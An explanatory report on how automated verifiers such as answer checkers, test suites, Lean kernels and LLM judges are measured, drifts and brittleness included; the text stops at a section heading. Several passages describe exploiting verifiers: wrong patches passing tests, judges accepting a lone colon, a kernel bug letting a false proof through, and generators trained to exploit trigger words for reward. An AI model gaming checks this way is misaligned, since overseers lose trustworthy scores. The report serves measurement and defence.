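# Measuring Drift and Brittleness in Automated Verifiers

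## What is an automated verifier, and what does its accuracy measure?

An automated verifier is a program or model that accepts or rejects a piece of work without a person looking at it. The work might be the number at the end of a maths solution, a change to a codebase, a formal proof or a chatbot's reply. Developers use verifiers to turn model outputs into benchmark scores and to block harmful text before it reaches users. They also use verifiers to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a standard way of teaching language models to reason, the verifier's decision is the reward. The system whose outputs the verifier checks is called the generator, or the policy during training.

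Teams tend to measure a verifier's accuracy once, on a fixed sample, and then rely on that figure while the verifier, its inputs and the generator all change. The verifier can become less reliable over time (drift), and its verdicts can depend on irrelevant details, such as a full stop after a correct answer (brittleness). An accuracy figure can hide both problems, so it helps to understand first how it is calculated.

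### The main kinds of verifier

An answer checker extracts the final answer from a response, normalises the notation and compares the result with an answer key. It can reject a correct answer that is written differently from the key. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that preserve their mathematical meaning by construction, then ran four checkers on the rewrites. The best checker accepted 95.2% of them and the worst 53.8%, counting only the answer formats that each checker is meant to handle.

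A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares its behaviour with what the test writer expected. Failing a test is evidence that the program is wrong, but passing shows only that none of the checked faults turned up. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) builds a training method on this asymmetry. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured how often faulty patches pass. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote patches for the 500 software issues in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and 85.0% of them passed the hidden tests. A language-model auditor then wrote extra tests for each passing patch. An extra test counted against a patch only if the patch failed it and the known correct patch passed it. After this audit, 58.2% of the 500 patches remained accepted. The audit therefore overturned 134 of the 425 patches that had passed, or about 32% (the paper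 reports 26.8%, which is a share of all 500).

Tests can also be too strict when they require some quirk of the reference solution. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes SWE-ABS, a project to strengthen the same benchmark's tests. Its developers found that in 53 of the 500 tasks, their new tests were tied to the behaviour of a particular patch, and they had to revise or remove those tests. The *SWE-Proof* audit may have a similar problem, because it treats a departure from the known patch as evidence of a fault.

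A proof checker tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the rules of a logic. In the proof language Lean, a small program called the kernel does this. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. By the next day dozens of people had compiled it and several independently written checkers had accepted it, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had separately vetted the formal wording of the hypothesis, because a kernel cannot check whether that wording is right. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, rebuilt the whole archive from source and also distinguishes whether a statement is derivable, whether the checking program is sound, and whether the statement captures the intended claim.

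The last of these causes a lot of trouble in practice. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports 4,833 findings from automated checks of five Lean benchmarks and their forks. Some findings are duplicates across forks, and 398 have a mechanical certificate. Some theorems had contradictory hypotheses, from which anything follows, so a trivial proof would pass.

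When no answer key, test or formal statement exists, developers often prompt a language model to read the work and give a verdict. Such a judge is flexible, but its verdicts are hard to predict. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), directly prompted models missed the flaws in invalid proofs and raised pedantic objections to valid ones. An agent that checked proofs step by step found the fatal flaw in each of the 10 invalid proofs.

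A reward model gives each response a score, and it becomes a verifier once someone sets the score at which to accept. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the maths reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong responses in that test were artificial corruptions, which may be easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes.

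Safety classifiers screen text for harm. They are usually detectors, meaning verifiers built to reject one kind of bad output. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol) proposes a filter in which several language-model checkers vote on each output and the system regenerates it until enough of them approve. The operator chooses the number of votes that reaches a target failure rate at the lowest cost.

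### Errors and their names

Scoring a verifier requires reference labels, which are the correct verdicts supplied by human graders, an exact check or another source that people trust more than the verifier. A false accept passes an output that the labels mark as bad, and a false reject refuses one that they mark as good. Xin counts crashes and timeouts separately. One of the four checkers returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites but was right about every rewrite it did judge, so counting its crashes as rejections would have hidden what needed fixing.

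A verifier's error rate measures how often it disagrees with the people who labeled the data, and their labels can also be wrong or open to argument. Gupta and Joshi estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of graded reasoning steps, are wrong. In a more debatable case, the step-by-step proof agent flagged a proof because it inverted the entries of a matrix although the stated condition allowed zeros on the diagonal. The human expert had relied on an unstated convention that those entries are positive. The agent's decision counts as a false reject under that expert's label, but a stricter expert would have agreed with the agent.

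The literature has no settled names for the two errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "false positive" for accepting a wrong answer, because a positive verdict there means approval. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, the same phrase means rejecting a valid proof, because a positive verdict there means that a flaw exists. Builders of harm detectors normally use the phrase this second way, calling a harmless message that their filter blocks a false positive. A reader who assumes that "a 5% false-positive rate" means the same thing in a paper on judges and a paper on detectors will therefore mistake one error for the other. The terms "false accept" and "false reject" avoid this confusion.

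The false-accept rate is the share of bad outputs that the verifier passes, and the false-reject rate is the share of good outputs that it rejects. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are good. For a detector, it usually means the share of flagged outputs that are bad. In the *SWE-Proof* audit, the test suite's precision was 291 out of 425, or 68%.

Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in *TinyV* (2025) of 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected. Judged by the agreement of two language models, 38.5% of these responses were correct, so the precision of the rejections was about 61%. The 38.5% is easily confused with the share of all correct answers that the checker rejected, which can't be calculated from it.

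A useful summary of the two error rates is J, which statisticians know as Youden's index:

J = 1 − false-accept rate − false-reject rate

J equals the probability of accepting a good output minus the probability of accepting a bad one. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier that accepts everything or decides by coin toss has a J of 0, because its verdicts carry no information about the output. If J is negative, reversing every verdict would improve the verifier. J also appears in *Rate or Fate?*, where Rad, Filom and colleagues develop a theory of training on noisy verdicts to find out when noise only slows learning and when it reverses it.

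J needs a yes-or-no verdict. When a verifier gives a score instead, moving the acceptance threshold trades false accepts against false rejects, and the ROC curve plots that tradeoff at every threshold. The area under the curve, AUC, is the chance that a random good output scores above a random bad one, with ties counted as half. A verifier no better than chance gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. For a yes-or-no verdict, AUC equals (1 + J)/2, so it adds no information beyond J. AUC's weakness is that it averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. *ROC-N-Reroll* (Dorner et al., 2026) proves that when a generator draws many candidates and a verifier selects among them, the accuracy of the result depends on the shape of the ROC curve. It also proves that performance with few candidates generally cannot predict performance with many. Two verifiers with the same AUC can therefore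 perform very differently when selecting among many candidates.

### What accuracy averages over

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the reference labels. If a fraction g of the outputs are good, then

accuracy = g × (1 − false-reject rate) + (1 − g) × (1 − false-accept rate)

and g belongs to the sample, or really to the generator that produced it. The verifier has no influence on it.

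Suppose a detector screens 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are bad, and both of its error rates are 5%. It rejects 95 of the 100 bad outputs and 495 of the 9,900 good ones, so only 95 of its 590 rejections are right, a precision of 16%. Its accuracy is 95%, while a program that accepts everything has an accuracy of 99% on the same outputs and catches none of the bad ones. The detector has the higher J, at 0.90 compared with 0 for the program. If half of the outputs were bad, 95% of the same detector's rejections would be right.

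Published error rates produce the same effect. Gupta and Joshi report results from Cai and colleagues, who tested two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Xin attributes a false-reject rate near 38% to Cai and colleagues, which is hard to reconcile with either verifier's rate and may be the *TinyV* figure, which has a different denominator. The 10.4% is closer to the result in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), which found that rule-based checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average across several maths datasets.

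The table shows the accuracy each verifier would have if its error rates stayed the same while the generator's answers went from mostly wrong to mostly right. AceMath-7B-RM is included for comparison, though its error rates come from different data.

| Verifier | False accepts | False rejects | J | Accuracy, 10% of answers right | Accuracy, 90% of answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | 99.0% | 90.6% |
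| Language-model verifier | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 68.1% | 82.1% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 94.3% | 64.5% |

The reward model's measured accuracy is 26 points higher than the language-model verifier's when a weak generator produces the answers, but more than 17 points lower when a strong one does, even though neither verifier has changed. The rule-based checker's accuracy falls eight points between the weak and strong generators because it errs only on correct answers, which the strong generator produces more often.

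Reporting the two error rates separately removes the dependence on g, but each rate is still an average over the inputs in the sample. *Cross-Family Symbolic Verification for Contamination-Robust Selective Prediction on LLM Math Reasoning* studied models that write both a solution and the checks for it. The false acceptance rate on MATH-500 was 13.8% overall, but it was 1.4% for problems at the easiest level and 30.8% for those at the hardest. A team that uses such a verifier mainly for hard problems should expect a rate close to 30.8%.

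Averages are also a poor guide to whether someone can cause an error on purpose. One of Xin's four checkers tolerates a relative error of one part in ten thousand, so it rejects every answer that is off by one when the correct answer is below 10,000 and accepts every such answer from 10,000 up. Its false-accept rate over Xin's 1,287 trials was 16.0%, but that figure depends only on how many large numbers were in the test set. Because the errors aren't random, a person or training process that finds the threshold can get a wrong answer accepted every time.

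Even proof checkers have this problem. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that Lean's checkers had run for years with very few bugs that could let a false theorem through, until AI models became good at finding such bugs in 2026. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, which he had produced with AI assistance. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains that the proof was invalid and passed only by exploiting a bug in the kernel. In the release notes for the 28 July fix, Lean (2026) warns that a malicious program could use the bug to get any theorem accepted. Breitner adds that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean without being asked to. Still, a test on ordinary proofs on 24 July would almost certainly have put the kernel's false-accept rate at zero. Nobody could have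 predicted from that figure that the kernel would accept Kumar's file, and the figure would have applied only to the version that Lean's developers replaced four days later.

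## What do drift and brittleness mean?

A reliability figure for a verifier depends on three things, and any of them can change after the measurement. Call the verifier V and the distribution of inputs it receives P. The standard, h, is the rule that gives each input its correct verdict. Accuracy is then

R(V, P, h) = the probability that V(x) = h(x), for an input x drawn from P

If the verifier samples its verdicts, as language-model judges often do, the probability is also taken over that randomness. The false-accept rate, the false-reject rate and J also depend on V, P and h, so the reasoning below applies to them as well.

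Drift comes from a change in V, P or h, whereas brittleness is a property of the verifier at a single point in time. Brittleness often concerns inputs that P rarely produces, such as a right answer in unusual notation or a wrong answer designed to pass.

### Splitting a fall in accuracy

Suppose a verifier agreed with its reference labels 94% of the time last year and agrees 81% of the time now. Since then, the provider has updated the judge model, a new generator has replaced the old one, and the graders have adopted a stricter rubric. The team can estimate how much each change contributed to the 13-point drop by changing one thing at a time.

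| Verifier | Inputs | Standard | Accuracy | Loss from this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | 0.94 | |
| New | Old | Old | 0.92 | 0.02, instrument drift |
| New | New | Old | 0.85 | 0.07, input shift |
| New | New | New | 0.81 | 0.04, standard shift |

The losses add up to exactly 0.13 because each row starts where the previous one ended. Splitting the loss is useful because the causes need different repairs. A team can recalibrate a changed judge or return to the old version, but a changed standard requires a new rubric and new labels.

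Ordinary monitoring produces only the 0.94 and the 0.81. The team can get the 0.92 only if it kept last year's inputs and labels and runs the new judge on them. A fixed, human-labelled anchor set serves this purpose, and *Who Drifted* (2026) uses one in its test for a changing judge. The 0.85 takes more work because somebody has to grade the new inputs by last year's rubric.

The shares also depend on the order of the steps. Suppose the old judge scores 0.91 on the new inputs under the old standard. If the team changes the inputs first, accuracy falls from 0.94 to 0.91, and then to 0.85 when it switches to the new judge. Input shift now accounts for three points instead of seven, and instrument drift for six instead of two. Both calculations are correct. The new judge is two points worse than the old one on old inputs and six points worse on new inputs, so four points of the loss appear only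 when both have changed, and each calculation adds them to the share of whichever change comes later.

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) addresses the same problem for a fixed prediction model whose data change in several ways at once. It uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. The rule averages each factor's contribution over every possible order of changes. In the example, if the standard still changes last, the rule would assign four points to the judge and five to the inputs. If the judge, inputs and standard can change in any order, there are six orders, and the team needs eight accuracy figures. Some of those figures require running the old judge on new inputs, which is impossible if the provider has withdrawn it.

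Averaging removes the dependence on order, but the average isn't always the number a team needs. A team considering a return to the old judge, for example, needs the six-point difference, because the old judge would have to evaluate the new inputs.

A fall in accuracy is also harder to explain when the old and new inputs barely overlap. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, study a model that predicts employment from demographic data with 70% accuracy in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. To find out how much of the fall comes from a changed link between demographics and employment, they reweight the data towards a shared distribution, so that they compare the states only on kinds of people who are common in both. The rest of the fall comes from the change in who is in the data.

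The same limit applies to verifiers. If last year's rubric covered only proofs in prose and the generator now writes formal ones, the rubric may not determine how to grade the new inputs. In that case, the 0.85 in the table is undefined. The team can still measure standard shift on the inputs that both rubrics cover, but it has to report the rest separately.

### The same ideas in metrology and statistics

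Metrology, the science of measurement, has terms for much of this. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains the International Vocabulary of Metrology. Its entry *4.21 instrumental drift* defines drift as a change over time in an instrument's readings that comes from changes in the instrument itself. A note excludes changes in the quantity being measured or in any recognised outside influence. For example, a bathroom scale has not drifted if its reading rises because its owner has gained weight. Likewise, a judge that rejects more answers because the generator has got worse shows no instrumental drift.

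The JCGM entry doesn't fit judge models perfectly, because it describes "continuous or incremental" change, such as that of a wearing spring, whereas a judge model usually changes all at once when someone replaces it. A metrologist might prefer to call the replacement a new instrument. "Instrument drift" is still a convenient name for both kinds of change, because users of a hosted model may not know that it has been replaced.

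A team has to know how often a verifier's verdicts vary under unchanged conditions before it can call a changed verdict drift. Metrologists call the closeness of repeated readings under the same conditions repeatability. JCGM's *2.20 repeatability condition of measurement* specifies the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, over a short period. For an LLM judge, that means sending the same item with the same prompt to the same model version several times in quick succession. The share of verdicts that differ is the noise floor, which may not be small. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, found that identical requests under a fixed model name returned different rankings even on the same day.

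Reproducibility is the closeness of readings across different locations, operators and measuring systems. JCGM adds that a specification should list which conditions changed and which did not, as far as is practical. For verifiers, a natural version is to give the same items to different judge models. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, examines agreement both within one judge and between judges. To measure the former, it had GPT-4o mini score a sample of 200 items per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the mean scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. That was narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but about as wide as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking, so noise that is harmless for the first comparison can be too large for the second.

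Most of this vocabulary concerns quantities such as length, but a verifier's "accept" and "reject" are categories. Chemists have already adapted it for categories. IUPAC's definition of *repeatability condition* repeats the JCGM's list of requirements almost word for word but replaces "measurement" with "examination", the term for assigning something to a category. The draft fourth edition of the vocabulary, which ISO/IEC put to a ballot in April 2026, has a new chapter on such examinations.

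Statisticians usually start from the opposite situation, in which the model stays fixed and the world changes. Input shift is what they call covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each correct label given the input stays the same. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) uses "class drift" for standard shift, where that probability changes. Its example is a change in tax law, after which different taxpayers count as compliant.

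"Concept drift" is a less precise term. Webb and colleagues and the survey *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) use it for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, including a change in the inputs alone. Other writers use it only for a change in the distribution of labels given the inputs. A vendor who promises to detect concept drift could mean either, and neither definition covers a change in the verifier.

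When we borrow the statistical definitions, we also need to be careful about what X contains. Suppose a verifier reads only the final number of a solution, but the standard also requires sound reasoning. If the generator starts guessing, a smaller share of the solutions with the right number will be sound. Someone who records only the final numbers will see the labels change for identical inputs and wrongly conclude that the standard has changed. If the record includes the full solutions, the change shows up as an input shift. The x in R(V, P, h) should therefore include everything the standard depends on, even the parts the verifier ignores.

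### Two definitions of brittleness

Metrologists also measure how much a reading changes when an irrelevant condition changes. JCGM's *4.22 variation due to an influence quantity* compares two readings of the same value under two settings of an outside condition, such as temperature. For a verifier, the irrelevant condition might be the notation of an answer or a full stop after it. There are too many such conditions to test one by one, so a definition of brittleness has to specify which changes count and how to combine them.

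One definition looks at the worst case for each item. Let E(x) be a set containing x and edited versions of x that have the same correct verdict. Then worst-case accuracy is

W(V, P, h, E) = the probability that V(x′) = h(x) for every x′ in E(x), for an input x drawn from P

An item counts toward W only if the verifier judges every version of it correctly. The original is one of those versions, so W can't be higher than R. The gap between them measures how much the verifier's correctness depends on presentation.

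W can be much lower than an average over edits. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of equivalent rewrites of correct answers, with ten rewrites per answer. The share of answers accepted in every rewrite is 95% if the rejections are concentrated on as few answers as possible, but only 50% if each rejection falls on a different answer. Xin's acceptance rates for rewritten answers are averages, so they don't show how many answers are accepted in every tested form.

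This definition differs from the flip rate, which counts changed verdicts whether or not the original verdict was right. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) similarly defines a judge bias score as the expected frequency of flips under changes that are irrelevant to the task. A verifier that accepts everything has a flip rate of zero, but its worst-case accuracy is only the share of outputs that are good.

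People can reasonably disagree about which edits belong in E. Changing "1/2" to "0.5" preserves the right verdict in most maths tests, but not when the test asks for a fraction in lowest terms. Whether a verifier is brittle under an edit therefore depends on h, and a new rubric can turn a brittle verdict into a correct one. A figure for W also means little without a description of E, because adding edits can lower W but never raise it.

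The other definition asks how easily someone can get a bad output accepted. Choose a search method and a budget of B attempts per task. The measure is

S(B) = the probability that at least one of B attempts on a task is a false accept

Here the searcher can write anything and need not preserve the meaning of an existing answer. That matters because some outputs that fool judges aren't edits of a serious attempt. For example, Gupta and Joshi cite work in which language-model judges approved a response consisting of a single colon.

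If each attempt is a wrong answer with an independent 5% chance of passing, S(B) = 1 − 0.95^B, which is 5% for one attempt, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty. Real attempts are rarely independent. In an experiment on SWE-bench Verified that Gupta and Joshi report, an attacker got a patch known to be wrong past the tests on 18.4% of the sampled tasks in one attempt, and on 28.5% with repeated attempts. If every attempt on every task had an independent 18.4% chance of success, two attempts would have been enough to reach about 33%. Some test suites are probably easy to fool and others hard, so extra attempts mostly help on the easy ones.

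S(B) covers only false accepts, because selection and training favor outputs that the verifier accepts. One could define a similar search for false rejects, which would matter if someone were trying to make a filter block innocent messages.

### Equal error rates, different verifiers

The two definitions distinguish verifiers that score the same on a fixed sample. For example, suppose two verifiers both accept every correct answer. The first, a random verifier, also accepts each wrong answer with a probability of 5%. The second, a phrase verifier, accepts a wrong answer exactly when it contains a certain phrase, which 5% of wrong answers currently do. Both have a false-accept rate of 5% and a J of 0.95, but if the phrase becomes more common among wrong answers, only the phrase verifier's false-accept rate rises.

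| Wrong answers with the phrase | False accepts, random verifier | False accepts, phrase verifier | J, random verifier | J, phrase verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 5% | 50% | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 5% | 100% | 0.95 | 0 |

The decomposition correctly assigns the whole loss to input shift, since neither the verifier nor the standard has changed. But the verifier had this weakness from the start, and measuring its worst-case accuracy would have revealed it. If half of all answers are correct, both verifiers have an accuracy of 97.5%. The only edit allowed in this example is adding the phrase. The phrase verifier's worst-case accuracy is then 50%, because every wrong answer has a version that passes. The random verifier's is about 95% if it makes a new random choice for each version.

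A blind search would not separate the two verifiers so easily, because someone who submits ten ordinary wrong answers, chosen at random, has the same 40% chance of a false accept with either one. But the wrong answers that the phrase verifier accepts all share the phrase, and a searcher who notices it will succeed every time from then on. There is no such pattern to find in the wrong answers that the random verifier accepts. S(B) should therefore be reported with the search method as well as the budget.

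A generator can learn to exploit a verifier's systematic errors during training. Gupta and Joshi describe controlled arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, who deliberately built such errors into verifiers. When the verifier rewarded wrong answers containing the word "python", the share of problems that the model solved on its first try ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained without the fault. When the verifier instead rewarded wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", the share levelled off at 64.3%. The model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because it gave too little advantage over answering correctly. So a systematic error doesn't always ruin training. A team can't tell which kind of error it has from the false-accept rate alone, but it might be able to by looking for a common feature in the accepted wrong answers.

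### Steady verdicts can be wrong

A judge that accepts every long answer and rejects every short one has a noise floor of zero and no instrument drift, because its verdict on a given answer never changes, but it is close to useless. Repeatability and reproducibility measure agreement between readings, so they do not detect a bias that all the readings share. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that when language models evaluate other language models' evaluations, the results can become consistent with one another while moving away from human judgment, so it rejects agreement among model judges as sufficient validation.

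Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found a striking case. They gave old and new versions of three open-weight judges the same machine-learning research proposals, so any difference beyond ordinary noise had to come from the judge. They distinguish three ways for a judge to change:

- Its origin moves, so it becomes harsher or more lenient but keeps the items in the same order. Recalibrating the scores can fix this.
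- Its ordering changes, so some items that used to score higher now score lower. The team has to score the items again.
- It loses resolution and gives many different items the same score. Recalibration cannot recover the lost information.

When Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1 as a judge, its scores lost resolution. The new version gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, though the mean score alone suggested that it was just more lenient. If a pipeline had selected the top 30% of proposals, 59% of that selection would have changed. The new version still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and its lists of defects still distinguished good proposals from flawed ones, but its final scores no longer did. A repeatability test alone would have made the new version look excellent, because a judge that gives nearly everything the same score will repeat its scores most of the time.

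A sound proof kernel, fixed at one version, will give the same verdict on the same file next year. But if the verdict is meant to show whether somebody has solved the original problem, it can be wrong every time, because the formal statement may misstate that problem.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues show how this happens in Lean benchmarks. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and division by zero gives zero. A formal statement can therefore look right but mean something else. Other statements leave out part of the task, such as the request to determine when an inequality becomes an equality. One problem in ProverBench had two variables swapped before anyone translated it, so even a faithful translation would have been false. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also describe how an AI system called Aristotle solved only a weaker version of Problem 124, from a list of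 Erdős's problems, than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake until the system found a trivial proof.

Most of the audit's 4,833 findings are warnings that a person would have to check. Of the 398 proven defects, 208 are in ProverBench, which has only 325 problems, and 141 are in the full version of FormalMath, which has 5,560. All 199 findings of unsound assumptions are also in ProverBench. Dividing 398 by the audit's total of 10,318 problems would give a misleading error rate for Lean benchmarks in general.

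These defects can make scores too low or too high. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with proven defects. Two AI provers had scored zero on them because the statements were unprovable, but after the corrections one solved three and the other solved two. In another benchmark, ProofNet, some statements were weaker than the original problems, and repairing them lowered the provers' pass rates. In a benchmark with both faults, the overall pass rate could look plausible even though many individual problems were scored incorrectly.

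Drift occurs only when the files change. Benchmark maintainers do change them, and Lean's mathematical library, mathlib, changes too. When ProofNet first appeared, mathlib had no definition of a "perfect set", so a ProofNet statement about perfect sets spelled one out. A later version of the benchmark uses mathlib's own definition. Mathematicians treat the two definitions as interchangeable, but in Lean someone has to prove that they are equivalent before a proof can move from one to the other. An old proof may therefore fail against the new statement.

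Whether to call that instrument drift or input shift depends on what "the verifier" includes. If it includes only the kernel, the formal statement is part of the input. If it includes the whole test setup, the statement and the library are part of the verifier, and editing either one changes the instrument. Either definition works if a team chooses it before measuring and keeps to it. The audit covers seven variants of the miniF2F benchmark alone, and papers often don't identify the one used, so readers of published results often can't make this choice themselves.

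## How can we tell that the verifier itself has changed?

We can check a verifier for instrument drift by rerunning it on old inputs and checking whether its verdicts have changed. This works well for an ordinary program pinned to one version, such as an answer checker or a proof kernel, because any changed verdict, apart from an occasional timeout, means that someone has altered the program or the machine it runs on. Language-model judges are harder to test because their verdicts can change even when nobody has changed anything. Any comparison over time therefore has to start with the judge's noise floor, the rate at which its verdicts differ when the unchanged judge is rerun on the same inputs.

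### How often a judge disagrees with itself

Zhu and Zhang ran into this problem while trying to test whether a language model could tell from part of a solution whether the final answer would be right. Before collecting data, they set thresholds for how repeatable the model's readings had to be. The model failed to meet them in both campaigns, so they published an audit of the failure instead of answering the original question. The audit covers 52,988 request attempts, but its main results rest on much smaller samples of 31 groups of solutions and 100 repeated requests.

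In the first campaign, a Qwen model read all or part of each of four solutions to an arithmetic problem and estimated the probability that the solution was correct. The model ran at temperature zero, so it always chose the most probable next token instead of sampling one. Repeating a tenth of the measurements hardly changed the probabilities. The median change was 0.007, within the allowed 0.03. But the order of the four solutions changed a great deal. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.400, well below the required 0.90.

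In the second campaign, the model ranked ten solutions at once. At least 24 hours later, Zhu and Zhang resent 100 of the requests, byte for byte. The model gave the same ranking for only 78 of them, below the threshold of 99. Every request had gone through, every reply had the right format, and the recorded metadata were the same on both days.

Waiting a day made no measurable difference to the judge's rankings, because the judge disagreed with itself about as much within a day as across days. The researchers had first called the disagreement "overnight drift", a natural conclusion from one run per day. They then sent the same 100 requests five times on each of two days. The median agreement between two runs was 0.805 on the same day and 0.800 across days. A second round over five days gave 0.815 and 0.810. Same-day agreement also varied, from 78% of rankings on the noisiest of the five days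 to 82.5% on the best days, and nothing the researchers had recorded would have identified the noisiest day in advance.

### Why identical requests get different replies

Setting the temperature to zero removes deliberate randomness but not rounding errors. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, gives a simple example in which a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

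A shared server processes many users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch affects how the processor splits up its sums, and so the order in which it adds the terms. The same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers depending on how busy the server is. Usually this has no visible effect. But if two possible next tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny numerical change can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the reply may then differ.

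Thinking Machines sent a large Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the company replaced the relevant low-level programs with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test, the batch-invariant version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

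Zhu and Zhang found that rankings varied within a day at all four providers they tested. Median same-day agreement on their 100 ranking requests was 0.879 for DeepSeek, 0.850 for OpenAI, 0.775 for Qwen and 0.740 for Mistral. Some providers return a "system fingerprint", a code meant to identify the server's configuration. OpenAI's took 19 values in one day, and replies with matching fingerprints agreed no more often than replies with different ones. DeepSeek's fingerprint never changed, but 12% of the rankings did. A constant model name and fingerprint are therefore poor evidence that a judge is behaving as it did before.

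They also ran an open-weight judge on their own server, using batch-invariant programs. Excluding malformed replies, 98.7% of rankings agreed with no other traffic, and 89.3% agreed with eight other streams of requests running. The disagreement rate therefore rose 8.4-fold, to a level typical of the commercial services. Load alone can evidently cause this much instability, at least on that server, but the experiment doesn't establish that load is the cause at the four providers. The result also conflicts with the perfect result from Thinking Machines, since other people's requests should not affect batch-invariant programs. The two tests used different models, hardware and prompts. A team that needs exact repeatability should test its own server under realistic load and not rely on a setting labelled "deterministic".

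Providers can also deliberately change the software around a model. According to Anthropic's documentation, a model ID fixes the weights, but updates to components such as request routers and safety classifiers occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. Whether these differences count as noise or drift is partly a matter of definition, but the practical difference for someone using the judge is that the effects of an update persist.

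### The floor depends on the question

Judges in ordinary use are often much steadier than these figures suggest. Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that their task design made the problem worse. The model that wrote the solutions was right 78% of the time, and only 16% of the problems had a mixture of right and wrong solutions. In the rest, the judge had to rank four solutions that were all right or all wrong. The smallest gap between neighbouring probabilities had a median of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a typical change of 0.007 was enough to change the ranking.

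Averaging doesn't help much in a case like that. In a simulation with up to 748,000 calls, the correlation never reached the required 0.90 in 500 attempts, because a third of the groups contained exact ties and most of the other gaps were tiny. On solutions built with known errors and grouped by the size of the error, the judge still ranked the correct solution above a flawed one in 76% to 99% of comparisons, depending on the group. The differences between groups came mostly from the kinds of error in them, and a bigger error was generally no easier for the judge to spot than a smaller one of the same kind.

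A complete ranking of ten solutions is also unusually fragile, because it contains 45 pairs and a single swap makes two rankings count as different. In the next-day test, only 78% of the complete rankings matched, but the top choice matched 95% of the time and the order of a given pair matched 98.6% of the time. Someone who chose the measure after seeing the results could have called the same replies unstable or almost perfectly stable.

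Simple verdicts vary less when the same judge repeats them. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports flip rates of 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini at temperature zero, and over 13% for both at temperature one. GPT-4.1-mini's flips were concentrated in a few questions. It was perfectly consistent on 22 of 29, but had a flip rate of 50% on one of the others. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70% at temperature one.

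In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) asked judges yes-or-no questions about whether a text followed its instructions. Their verdicts agreed across repeated runs more than 99% of the time, but their explanations were much less stable. For some instructions that required counting, the most common explanation appeared in only about 19% of runs, because the judge reported a different number of words each time. A team that uses only the verdict can ignore this, but a team that also shows users the explanation is showing them something that varies much more between runs.

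So a team should measure the floor on its own items, with the output it actually uses, before deciding how much disagreement counts as a failure. Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot with about 2% of their calls would have shown that neither of their thresholds was attainable. If the floor is too high, combining several calls can lower it. Zhu and Zhang's simulations suggest that two rankings, each combined from five calls, would be identical 98% of the time, provided the team fixes the number of calls and the combining rule in advance.

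### Comparing two versions

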